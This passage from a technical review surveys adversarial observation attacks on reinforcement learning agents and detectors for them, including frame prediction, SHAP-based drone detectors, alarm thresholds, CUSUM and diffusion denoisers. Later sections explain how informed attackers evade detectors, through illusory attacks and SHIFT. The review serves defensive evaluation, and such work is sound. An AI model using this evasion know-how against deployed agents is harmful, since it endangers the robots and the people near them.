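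Detectors that score single frames have a different advantage against short attacks. They can respond to the first altered frame, and if they miss it, they have another chance at the next. The extra chances help less when consecutive frames are so similar that the detector makes the same mistake on all of them.

### Is frame prediction too slow?

Hickling and colleagues argue that frame prediction may work poorly in complex scenes and that it significantly delays detection. Tests of video prediction in unfamiliar scenes support the first objection. The objection about delay is an assumption, since Hickling and colleagues do not measure it and Lin and colleagues give no running time for visual foresight.

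Visual foresight predicts each frame from earlier frames and actions, so it can make the prediction while the agent waits for that frame. The policy can also process the predicted frame in advance. When the real frame arrives, the policy processes it as usual, and the detector only has to compare the two short lists of probabilities that the policy produced. LSTM-AD has to wait for the real frame because it explains the agent's decision about that frame.

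Frame prediction thus adds almost no delay if it finishes within the interval between observations. On Atari that interval is 67 milliseconds, and the policy uses part of it. A small predictor for greyscale frames would probably meet this limit. A large pretrained video model, like the one in *Foresight*, may well be too slow for a fast robot, particularly if it shares a processor with the policy. Settling the question for the drone would require timing a current predictor on the drone's own computer, at the resolution of its depth images.

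### Why the faster drone detector was also more accurate

LSTM-AD was about 180 times faster than CNN-AD and 10 points more accurate. It was faster because explaining a hidden layer avoids most of the network. The longer history added almost no computing time, because the detector can store the SHAP values of the last nine decisions and calculate only the newest set.

The accuracy is harder to explain. The longer history is only one possible cause, since LSTM-AD also had more training data, collected in flight. Three other differences could have helped:

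- CNN-AD has to find the trace of an attack among 163,840 values, while LSTM-AD reads 480. With only a few thousand training examples, a network with so many inputs can easily learn accidental patterns.
- CNN-AD rescales the SHAP values to turn them into a picture. If it rescales each picture separately, it loses their overall size, which is part of what changes when an attack alters the yaw rate.
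- LSTM-AD trained for many more passes through its data and used a different training algorithm.

Speed may also have improved accuracy by making training data quicker to produce. LSTM-AD learned from 30,000 examples. Calculating SHAP values for 30,000 decisions would take more than four and a half days at 13.33 seconds each, but under ten minutes at 0.019 seconds each. If none of the ten-step windows overlapped, the examples would require 300,000 sets of SHAP values, which would still take only about an hour and a half at the faster speed.

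An experiment could separate these causes by training every version on the same flights. It should include the single-step version of LSTM-AD suggested earlier and a detector that takes pixel-level SHAP values as input without rescaling them.

### A common benchmark

A benchmark that could rank these detectors would have to fix the agents, the attacks, the scoring and the hardware.

*Pong* is a natural starting point for a benchmark, because it is the only game on which visual foresight, AD3 and the curvature detector have all been tested, and Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues have published their code. But *Pong* is unusually predictable. *Seaquest* would be a harder test, since new objects enter at random and the curvature detector had its lowest recall there. The benchmark would also need a drone or robot with continuous actions, which would require redesigning AD3. Researchers should all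 test the same trained policies, with several random starting points for each task.

The attacks should include FGSM, BIM, Carlini-Wagner, a universal perturbation and delayed observations. The same $\epsilon$ can be harmless to one policy and disastrous to another, so the organisers should set each attack's strength by its effect, such as a 25%, 50% or 90% loss of return, and publish the corresponding $\epsilon$ on the 0-to-1 scale. Some attacks should last one step, some five and some the whole episode. Detectors trained on attacked examples should be tested on at least one family of attacks that was not in their training data.

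Each detector's threshold should be set on one set of clean episodes, and the detector should then meet a stated false-positive rate on another. The main results would be recall per frame, the share of attacks detected before they end, and the detection delay in steps and seconds. Recall should be reported both for all perturbed frames and for only those that changed the action. For continuous actions, the organisers would have to decide how large a change counts, as Hickling and colleagues did.

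The timings should come from one machine that processes one observation at a time, as an agent does. Processing observations in batches can make the average time per observation look much shorter than the wait for a single decision. The results should list the detector's time separately from the policy's. They should also include the slowest decisions as well as the average, because one late decision can matter in flight.

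The comparison should include simple detectors as controls. The curvature detector would show how much can be detected from a single frame, and a detector trained on raw hidden-layer activations would show whether using SHAP values improves detection. Single-step versions of LSTM-AD and similar detectors would show how much history helps.

Researchers who design attacks would benefit as well. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether its attack could evade two detectors, using 1,000 attacked states from each attack method. One detector compares the states statistically with natural ones, and the other examines how an attack affects different layers of the network. The paper concludes that its attack can evade detection effectively. However, neither detector checks whether a state follows from the previous state and action, so the result doesn't show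 whether visual foresight or AD3 would catch the same attack.

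## Setting the alarm threshold and responding to an alarm

A benchmark can compare detectors at the same false-positive rate, but an operator has to choose a rate for a particular agent and decide what it does after an alarm. Hickling and colleagues stop the drone whenever the detector's score passes 0.5. That cutoff makes sense for training data that is half clean and half attacked, but in flight most steps are clean and every false alarm interrupts the mission.

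### A threshold from clean runs

The operator can set a threshold without examples of attacks. The agent runs in normal conditions while the detector records a score at every step. The operator then chooses a tolerable number of false alarms per hour and sets the threshold at the score that the normal runs exceeded that often.

At 13 steps a second, the maximum rate with LSTM-AD, 20 hours of flight produce 936,000 scores. An operator who accepts one false alarm an hour can set the threshold at the 21st-highest score, so that 20 scores exceed it. The false-positive rate is then one in 46,800 steps, or about 0.002%.

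High scores tend to come in bursts. If one gust of wind produced all 20 high scores, the drone would have stopped once, not 20 times, so counting bursts is better than counting steps. The operator should also check the threshold on new flights. Three hours without a false alarm is just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below one an hour.

The clean runs must include unusual but genuine scenes, or the threshold will be too low. Suppose the drone spends 1% of its time near large windows that confuse its laser scanner, and 10% of the steps there exceed the threshold. That adds about 47 high scores an hour to the one expected from clean runs without windows.

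Raising the threshold to allow for windows would let more attacks through everywhere else. An alternative is a separate threshold for each condition, such as each of the three altitude ranges in Wang and Aouf's Mars landing study. The agent then has to identify the condition from a source the attacker cannot alter, because otherwise the attacker could make it use the most lenient threshold.

### When attacks are rare

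Hickling and colleagues report 91% accuracy on validation data but do not separate missed attacks from false alarms. Assume that the detector correctly classifies 91% of attacked steps and 91% of clean ones, and that an attacker alters 1% of all steps. In 10,000 steps, the detector flags 91 of the 100 attacked steps and 891 of the 9,900 clean ones. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{91}{91 + 891} \approx 9\%$$

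At 13 steps a second, this means about 1.2 false alarms every second. The course is roughly 20 metres long, and at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the drone would travel about 1.3 metres between false alarms. A different split of the errors would change these figures.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.9%, assuming recall stayed at 91%. Even then, the drone would have a false alarm every eight or nine seconds. An operator who sets a target for precision should therefore also check the number of false alarms per hour.

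### Combining evidence over several steps

A simple remedy is to respond only after three alarms in a row. If errors were independent, the chance of three consecutive false alarms would be $0.09^3 \approx 0.07\%$, and the chance of detecting three consecutive attacked steps would be $0.91^3 \approx 75\%$. The drone would have about 31 separate false alarms an hour instead of more than one a second. A five-step attack contains three sets of three consecutive steps, so the detector would catch about 89% of such attacks. Waiting for three alarms would delay the response by two more steps, or 0.15 seconds.

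But LSTM-AD's errors are unlikely to be independent. Each window covers ten decisions and shares nine of them with the next, so three consecutive windows contain only 12 different decisions. Whatever caused one false alarm will often still be in the next window.

Suppose that after any error, the detector has an 80% chance of making the same error at the next step. The probability of three false alarms in a row is then $0.09 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 5.8\%$, about 80 times what it would be if errors were independent. The probability of detecting three attacked steps in a row also rises, to about 87%, because correct answers persist too. Only about 13% of the confirmed alarms would be real, slightly better than the 9% for single alarms.

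Waiting for three non-overlapping windows would reduce this problem, but they would cover 30 steps, or 2.3 seconds. A five-step attack could affect at most two of them, so the rule might never detect it. An operator who uses repeated alarms, or a rule like AD3's that requires high scores over part of a window, should measure the false-alarm rate of the whole rule on clean runs.

Cumulative-sum detection, or CUSUM, is a more principled way to combine scores. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial quality control. It keeps a running total:

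$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

Here $z_t$ is the detector's score, and $k$ lies between the average clean score and the average attacked score. Clean scores are mostly below $k$, so the total keeps returning to zero. During an attack the total climbs, and the detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit $h$. The operator can choose $h$ by running the calculation on clean recordings and counting the false alarms per hour.

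If the operator also knows how likely each score is on clean and attacked steps, they can replace $z_t - k$ with the logarithm of the score's probability on attacked steps divided by its probability on clean steps. For independent scores, this version has the shortest worst-case average detection delay for a given average time between false alarms.

With the assumed 91% rates, a flagged step is as strong evidence for an attack as an unflagged step is against one. CUSUM therefore adds one for each flagged step and subtracts one for each unflagged step, without going below zero. Suppose the limit is three, and the detector flags the first two steps of an attack, misses the third and flags the last two. The total goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and triggers an alarm, whereas the three-in-a-row rule misses the attack. If errors were independent, CUSUM would detect 95% of five-step attacks with about 34 false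 alarms an hour, compared with 89% and 31 for the three-in-a-row rule.

Overlapping windows invalidate these percentages too. They don't prevent the operator from setting $h$ on clean runs, because the recordings already contain the overlaps.

### What the agent does after an alarm

Hickling and colleagues write that there is "no real recourse" after detection and leave the choice of a correct action to future work. The table compares the main options.

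| Response | Cost of a false alarm | When it is unsafe | What an attacker gains by triggering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or hover | Lost time and battery charge | The agent cannot stop, or needs the altered sensor to hold its position | The agent stays where the attacker wants it |
| Hand over to a person | The person's time and attention | The next decision cannot wait for a person | The person grows tired of alarms and ignores them |
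| Switch to a simpler controller | Slower or clumsier behaviour | The controller reads the altered sensor or cannot do the task | The agent uses its weaker controller |
| Act on a predicted frame | The agent may miss a new object | The scene is unpredictable or the attack is long | The agent ignores a real obstacle |
| Denoise the observation | Some loss of accuracy | The altered scene looks realistic | The agent may lose a real detail |

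A lander cannot stop after an alarm, because it falls if it cuts its thrust and burns the fuel it needs for landing if it hovers. A person on Earth cannot take over during a Mars landing either, because a radio signal takes at least three minutes each way. The lander needs a response that keeps it flying, such as switching to a simpler controller that uses a separate altimeter.

A fallback controller helps only if it has information that the attacker has not altered. The drone's artificial potential field, the hand-written rule that steers it away from obstacles, could be a fallback only if it had the obstacles' locations. Hickling and colleagues note that in an unknown area a vision system would have to locate them. They switched the rule off in their attack tests to represent a drone that cannot identify obstacles.

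It can be easier for an attacker to trigger an alarm than to mislead the policy, because crude noise may be enough and the attacker does not have to cause any particular action. If every alarm stops the drone, a short burst of noise every few seconds could keep it from reaching its goal. The operator should check that the agent stays safe even if the alarms continue indefinitely.

Acting on a predicted frame keeps the agent moving, but an attacker could trigger the alarm just as a person steps in front of a robot, making the robot act on a predicted frame that doesn't show the person.

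### Reconstructing the observation with diffusion models

Several denoisers newer than the one in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data in small steps. These defences start from the agent's observation, which an attacker may have altered, rather than from pure noise as an image generator does.

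Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, applied this idea to simulated robots whose observations are lists of numbers. Their model reconstructs the current state from the altered observation, the last action and its own earlier reconstructions:

$$\hat{s}_t = G(\tilde{s}_t,\; a_{t-1},\; \hat{s}_{t-1}, \hat{s}_{t-2}, \ldots)$$

Yang and Xu's model uses up to ten denoising steps and averages 50 reconstructions made in parallel. To limit how much errors build up, they trained it on short sequences of its own reconstructions, much as Lin and colleagues trained their frame predictor. On a hopping robot, sequences of six steps worked about as well as longer ones.

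The tests of DMBP covered five policies trained from recorded data on three simulated robots. One attack tried 20 random perturbations and kept the one that changed the action most, and another kept the one with the lowest estimated future reward. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, DMBP raised the average score in 57 of 60 comparisons. In the worst of the other three, the score was 80 without DMBP and 59 with it. For one walking robot, the first attack cut the score from 93 to 7, and DMBP restored it to 66. Choosing the best of 20 random perturbations is a weak attack, so these results may overstate the protection against gradient-based attacks.

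DMBP can also fill in missing readings. Yang and Xu hid one to five of the robots' 11 or 17 readings, and policies trained on varied data lost little performance. If a detector can identify the altered reading, the agent could discard it and have DMBP fill it in, so the false value could not influence the reconstruction.

Some of DMBP's assumptions are hard to meet in practice. The model needs the true first state, so an attack that begins with the first observation could corrupt its history. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that the user has to set the number of denoising steps by hand for each type and size of noise. *ADG* (2025) notes that DMBP requires clean training data.

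Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, used diffusion on Atari frames. Their model makes four cleaned versions of each observation, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case value across them:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \min_{m \in M_t} Q(m, a)$$

$M_t$ is the set of cleaned versions, and $Q(m, a)$ is the estimated future reward for action $a$ if $m$ is the true observation. In *Pong*, a white bar always has a grey level of 236, but an attack with $\epsilon = 15/255$ can spread its pixel values between 221 and 251. No real frame has this variation within the bar, so the model can detect the change and remove most of it.

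Three attacks at this size made an undefended agent lose every point in *Pong*, while the defended agent scored between 19.3 and 19.7 out of 21. Most of this improvement came from cleaning the frames. Under the strongest attack, an ordinary DQN agent with one cleaned frame scored 18.8, compared with 19.3 for the full method. An operator could therefore add such a denoiser to an existing policy without retraining the policy.

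The table shows the downside of using the defence when there is no attack. The faster version uses a model trained to do the same denoising in fewer steps.

| Agent | *Pong* score, no attack | *Freeway* score, no attack | Frames per second in *Pong* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 | 34.0 | Not reported |
| Full diffusion model | 19.9 | 28.8 | 6.6 |
| Faster version | 20.8 | 31.2 | 93 |

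On Sun and Zheng's hardware, only the faster version can keep up with a typical Atari agent. They describe the method as independent of the attack's size, but they used 10 denoising steps against weaker attacks and 30 against the strongest. For the faster version in *Pong*, they changed the settings from attack to attack. An operator would not know the attack in advance, so the published scores may be somewhat optimistic.

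Sun and Zheng also tested an agent that receives only its coordinates on a map. Cleaning is poorly suited to this task because a shifted position is usually another valid position, so they instead used past observations and actions to generate 30 guesses at the true position. Under one attack, the undefended agent averaged −53 points and the defended agent averaged 176. Using only the guesses gave 46 points and using only worst-case choice gave −71, so this task needed both.

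Images can have the same problem. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that realistic perturbations consistent with past frames broke existing defences and cut rewards by more than half.

### Matching the threshold to the response

The right threshold depends on what an alarm costs. Let $\pi$ be the share of steps that an attacker alters, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of responding to a clean step, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the harm that a response prevents on an attacked one. Responding to a score $z$ is worthwhile when

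$$\frac{p(z \mid \text{attacked})}{p(z \mid \text{clean})} > \frac{1 - \pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Suppose $\pi$ is 1% and an unnecessary stop does a tenth of the harm that stopping during an attack might prevent. The right-hand side is then 9.9, so the drone should stop only if the score is about ten times as likely on an attacked step as on a clean one. If unnecessary denoising does only a thousandth of the harm that denoising might prevent, the right-hand side is about 0.1, and the drone should denoise even when the score is several times as likely on a clean step as on an attacked one.

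An operator could therefore set two thresholds, a low one for denoising and a high one for stopping or handing over control. Denoising only after an alarm also reduces the score lost when there is no attack. Sun and Zheng's full model lost about 15% of the normal score in *Freeway* when it denoised every frame. If the loss were proportional to the number of frames denoised, a detector with a 9% false-positive rate would reduce it to about 1.4%. However, the agent would act on every altered frame that the detector missed, because those frames would not be denoised.

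The agent also needs a rule for when to resume normal operation. With LSTM-AD's ten-step window, alarms may continue for about 0.7 seconds after an attack ends. The drone would avoid repeatedly stopping and starting if it resumed only after the score had stayed below a second threshold, lower than the alarm threshold, for longer than this delay.

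## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

An operator can use clean runs to estimate how often a detector will raise false alarms, but not how many attacks it will miss. An attacker who knows the detector can look for harmful observations that score below the threshold. Most published detection rates for agents were measured against static attackers, who don't try this. Research on image classifiers showed in 2017 that such rates can be a poor guide to how well a detector works against an attacker who knows it.

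### Ten image detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is the same as the static attacker. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

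Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had claimed, even against a strong attack that was not designed to evade them. Against the perfect-knowledge attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One of the ten was the dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues, which Lin and colleagues later adapted to Atari.

Two of the detectors learn from examples of attacks, as the drone and spacecraft detectors do. On handwritten digits, they caught 98.5% and 98% of the static attacker's images, but the perfect-knowledge attacker evaded both every time. To do so, it had to increase the average change to the image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, from 2.05 to only 2.26 for one detector and 2.31 for the other. On small colour photographs, the extra change was less than 5%. The detectors were already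 weak against the static attacker on these photographs, wrongly flagging 40% of clean images when they caught 70% of attacked ones.

Keeping the detector secret helped little. Carlini and Wagner report that a limited-knowledge attacker could also break the detectors by training a copy of the defence on separate data and attacking the copy.

### Why a static test says so little

A simplified calculation shows how the cost of avoiding a detector can be so small. Suppose that, close to one observation, the policy's preference and the detector's score both change in a straight line with the input. Each has one direction in which it changes fastest, and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. To shift the policy's preference by a given amount without moving the detector's score, the attacker needs a perturbation that is larger by a factor of

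$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - c^2}}$$

If $c$ is 0.4, the perturbation has to grow by 9%, which is close to what Carlini and Wagner measured on digits. If $c$ is 0.9, it has to more than double. Two unrelated directions among 28,224 pixel values are nearly always close to perpendicular, so $c$ is close to zero and the perturbation barely has to grow to avoid the detector. A static test cannot measure $c$, because the static attacker does not try to avoid the detector's direction. A detector can score 99% in such a test by responding to a feature of the attack that the attacker could easily remove.

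A weak test against an informed attacker can also mislead. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious way to set up the attacker's objective often made a detector look much more robust than it was. This may explain why the informed attacker often did less damage than the uninformed one in the adaptive test by Xiong, Eappen and colleagues. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's informed attacker did weaken their curvature detector, but a better attack might lower its recall further.

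Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) made the same point about later defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the designers had tried to test against informed attackers. Their main advice is to design an attack for each defence based on how it works, because no standard attack is enough.

### Frame prediction and the informed attacker

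Lin and colleagues tested visual foresight only against a static attacker, but they gave two reasons why temporal coherence might help against an informed one. First, the attacker cannot change frames that the agent has already stored. To fool both the frame predictor and the policy, the attacker has to start earlier, and the additional attacked steps should make the attack easier to detect. Second, they knew of no frame predictor that could be made to output an adversarial frame for a different network.

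The argument from memory is sound as long as the stored frames are clean, because the attacker then cannot influence the predicted frame. Even an attacker who knows the detector can change the action unnoticed only when the agent has no strong preference among actions. Otherwise, the attacker must first corrupt the stored frames.

Corrupting the history takes little extra work, however. Tekgul and Marchal's version of the detector reads three stored frames, so at 15 decisions a second the attacker needs to start only a fifth of a second earlier. An attacker who already perturbs every frame, as in many published tests, needs no extra steps.

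It is also doubtful that a longer attack is easier to spot. Preparatory frames do not have to change the agent's action, and visual foresight responds only to differences in the action probabilities, so it may flag these frames no more often than clean ones. Suppose the detector catches 20% of harmful frames and flags 1% of clean frames. If alarms are independent, adding four preparatory frames that are flagged at the clean rate raises the chance of at least one alarm only from 20% to 23%. If the detector caught 20% of the preparatory frames as well, the chance would rise to 67%. In the tests of LeWorldModel described earlier, attacks that altered every frame consistently were harder to detect than attacks that altered a single frame.

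The argument about predictors was based on what nobody had yet done in 2017, and later work has weakened it. Sun and colleagues built an attack called SHIFT around a diffusion model that generates the next frame from earlier frames and actions. They steer the model towards frames on which the policy chooses badly, so it is a frame predictor that outputs adversarial frames for another network. But the attacker controls this predictor, so SHIFT does not prove that an attacker could make the defender's own predictor do the same.

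Their tests of DMBP, the diffusion defence by Yang and Xu, come closer to answering that question. DMBP reconstructs each observation partly from history. When SHIFT supplied a false but self-consistent history, the agent with DMBP lost *Pong* by more than 20 points on average, so the reconstructed frames must often have led it to the wrong action. Sun and colleagues did not test visual foresight itself, and its predictor, unlike DMBP, does not read the altered current frame.

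The attacker may not need an adversarial prediction, because an accurate predictor will continue any plausible false path that the stored frames already show.

The two arguments together show only that stored frames give the detector a brief advantage at the start of an attack. An evaluator should therefore measure recall separately for the first few altered frames, and also test attacks that begin with the first observation, when the detector has no earlier clean frames for comparison.

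### Explanations and the informed attacker

Because SHAP values add up to the policy's output, an attack that changes the drone's yaw rate must also change the explanation. But the attacker only needs an explanation that would be normal for the new yaw rate.

To evade LSTM-AD, an attacker would have to make 48 hidden-layer values look normal, and could do so by changing depth images with 163,840 pixel values. A great many images produce nearly the same hidden-layer values, and some of them may be close to the true image. CNN-AD might be harder to fool because its explanation covers every pixel. If so, moving the calculation to a hidden layer made the detector faster but somewhat less resistant to informed attackers, though nobody has measured this.

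The ten-step window helps LSTM-AD much as stored frames help frame prediction. The attacker cannot alter the SHAP values of past decisions, so a sudden change from a normal explanation may stand out. As with frame prediction, the attacker can respond by starting the attack early or changing the explanation gradually.

Studies of classifiers show that explanations can be manipulated in several ways:

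- *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2020) comes closest to what an attacker of LSTM-AD would need. Its attacks made image classifiers give wrong answers while the explanations stayed similar to those of the clean images. It covered other explanation methods and not SHAP values.
- Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, did the reverse. They found small changes that kept the predicted label but greatly altered the explanation, including explanations from DeepLIFT, the method that DeepSHAP adapts. An attacker could use such changes to trigger false alarms without affecting the agent's action.
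- Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, studied a dishonest supplier of the model. They built classifiers that discriminated by race on real records but behaved innocently on the artificial inputs that SHAP creates when it fills in missing values. The explanations therefore looked harmless. This could matter to an operator who buys a policy from someone else, but an attacker who can alter only observations could not do it.

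None of the three studies of drone and spacecraft detectors included an attacker who knew about the detector. Their accuracies, mostly between 80 and 100%, therefore don't measure how well LSTM-AD and its successors would perform against such an attacker. The results from image classification give reason to expect a large drop in accuracy.

### When no coherence check can work

Some attacks would defeat every detector that relies on the agent's observations and actions, however well someone designed it. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, describe the limit in terms of whole trajectories, meaning the full sequence of what the agent observes and does. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of these trajectories in normal operation and $Q$ the distribution under attack. For any detector with false-positive rate $\alpha$ and miss rate $\beta$,

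$$\alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

The right-hand side is the KL divergence, the same measure that AD3 applies to actions. If it is zero, the detector's recall cannot exceed its false-positive rate. Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack with zero divergence a perfect illusory attack. They also study attackers who keep the divergence below a chosen limit.

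A small divergence hides the attacker for only a limited number of episodes, because the divergences of independent episodes add up. The table applies the inequality to an attack with a divergence of 0.05 per episode and a detector that examines all the episodes together and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean sets.

| Episodes observed | Total divergence | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|
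| 1 | 0.05 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 22% |
| 20 | 1 | 65% |
| 60 | 3 | 95% |

These are upper bounds, so a real detector may do much worse. They are useful to an operator whose agent repeats the same task many times, but not to one whose lander descends only once.

An attacker who stays hidden does less damage. In an example from Franzmeyer and colleagues, each episode has one step and starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3. The agent observes the state and picks one of two actions, earning an average return of 1. An attacker who always shows the wrong state cuts the return to 0. But the agent now observes A in two thirds of episodes instead of one third. The divergence is 0.23 per episode, so a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would need at least ten episodes to reach a recall of 90%.

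The perfect illusory attack always shows B when the state is A, but shows A only half the time when the state is B. The agent observes A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as in normal operation. The agent's average return is 1/6, so the attacker gives up a sixth of the possible damage to become undetectable.

The attacker could hide in this example because the starting state was random. In an environment with a fixed start and no randomness, the previous observations and actions completely determine the next observation. Any altered observation would then differ from the only one possible in normal operation, so a perfect illusory attack would be impossible. Attackers have more room to hide in less predictable environments, so *Seaquest*, where enemies appear at random, should offer more opportunities than *Pong*.

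The attacker must also track both the true state and everything the agent has observed and done, and be able to try out the agent's policy beforehand. The false observations may differ greatly from the true ones, so the attacker needs control over most of the sensor data. Delaying a camera would not be enough, because the images would show the effects of the agent's actions too late. The agent must also have no independent way to check its progress. A collision sensor that the attacker cannot alter would add true observations to the trajectory and could expose the deception.

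Franzmeyer and colleagues found in experiments that limited-divergence attacks were much harder for automated methods to detect than earlier attacks, and a small study suggested the same for human observers. They conclude that software alone may not protect an agent and recommend hardware and system-level defences as well as better detectors. According to Sun and colleagues, the attack method does not scale to images, so it is a more immediate concern for agents whose input is a few numbers than for those that use camera images.

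### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

SHIFT, from November 2025, is designed to produce realistic images without requiring identical statistics. When it altered every frame, all five defended agents lost at *Pong*, most of them by 20 points or more. One of these agents used Sun and Zheng's own diffusion defence, which had scored above 19 against noise attacks.

Sun and colleagues state that SHIFT cuts rewards by more than half, but in *Freeway*, two agents with defensive training scored at least 19 under every version of the attack, compared with 34 for an undefended agent without an attack. The attack took about 0.2 seconds per frame, three times the typical interval between decisions in Atari games.

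The detection experiment applied two standard alarm rules, one of them CUSUM, to the amount of image change between consecutive frames in *Freeway*. Neither rule detected SHIFT, but both also missed a one-degree rotation of the whole image, and neither used the agent's actions. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether visual foresight or a transition-based detector would detect SHIFT.

Sun and colleagues also argue that current attacks can achieve only two of three properties: changing the meaning of the scene, fitting the agent's past observations and staying close to the true scene. This suggests that a detector should look for the missing property. One version of SHIFT removes a pedestrian from an otherwise accurate image, and a good coherence check might notice the abrupt disappearance. Another version shows the car an imaginary drive in which it has already passed the crossing.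 The drive fits the car's past observations, but a single true observation would expose it. Faint noise fits the history and the true scene but leaves the pedestrian visible, which is why a denoiser can often remove the noise. This limit describes the attacks tested so far, and nobody has proved that a future attack could not have all three properties.

In February 2026, *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* reported that, under its attack, agents with three kinds of defensive training averaged between −12 and −1 in *Pong*, compared with 18 to 21 without an attack. Of the seven attacks tested, it was the most damaging in eight of the twelve combinations of agent and defence, and it took only about 2 milliseconds per frame. The attack relates each perturbation to earlier ones, but this does not make the altered observations consistent with the agent's actions, so coherence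 checks may still detect it.

### A test protocol

An evaluator can build on the order that Carlini and Wagner used, which starts with the static attacker, moves on to the perfect-knowledge attacker and ends with the limited-knowledge one:

1. **Define the attacker.** State which inputs the attacker can alter, by how much, from which step on and with how much computing time. Report results with and without the time limit, because faster hardware or a precomputed attack may remove it.
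2. **Fix the false-positive rate.** Set the threshold on clean episodes and keep it the same for every attack. If the evaluator adjusts it for each attack, the results describe a detector that no operator could run.
3. **Use held-out attacks.** Test at least one family of attacks that was absent from training, including one that inserts realistic content. Sun and colleagues show why this matters. A classifier trained to recognise images from diffusion models caught over 95% of ordinary ones but less than 5% of SHIFT's. If a static attack already gets through, the detector has failed and needs no harder test.
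4. **Attack the policy and the detector together.** The informed attacker should take account of everything that affects the alarm, including the frame predictor or SHAP calculation and the stored history. The evaluator should try several objectives and starting points and report the result that is worst for the defender.
5. **Repeat with limited knowledge.** If only the informed attacker succeeds, test one who has to train a copy of the detector. This shows how much the operator gains by keeping the detector secret.
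6. **Check the attack.** An informed attacker should do at least as well as a static one, who has fewer options. Against a single-frame detector, an attacker with no size limit should nearly always succeed, because a genuine frame can replace the true one. If either check fails, the attack needs more work before the result counts in the detector's favour.
7. **Report reward and detection together.** Give the recall, the delay before the first alarm and the agent's return, both when it ignores alarms and when it responds to them.

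Invented results for a *Pong* agent show why the last step needs all these figures.

| Attacker | Attacked episodes detected | Return, alarms ignored | Return, agent responds to alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 99% | −20 | 18 |
| Informed | 10% | 5 | 6 |

The informed attack lowers the agent's return much less than the uninformed attack when the agent ignores alarms. With the full defence running, it does more harm, because it seldom triggers an alarm for the agent to respond to. The detector still has some value, because an attacker who avoids it must settle for doing less damage than an undefended agent would suffer. An evaluator who reported only the 99% or only the 10% would miss this.

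The number of test episodes limits how low an attack success rate an evaluation can establish. To show with 95% confidence that an informed attacker succeeds less than 1% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 independent episodes without a successful attack. The result covers only the attack that the evaluator ran.
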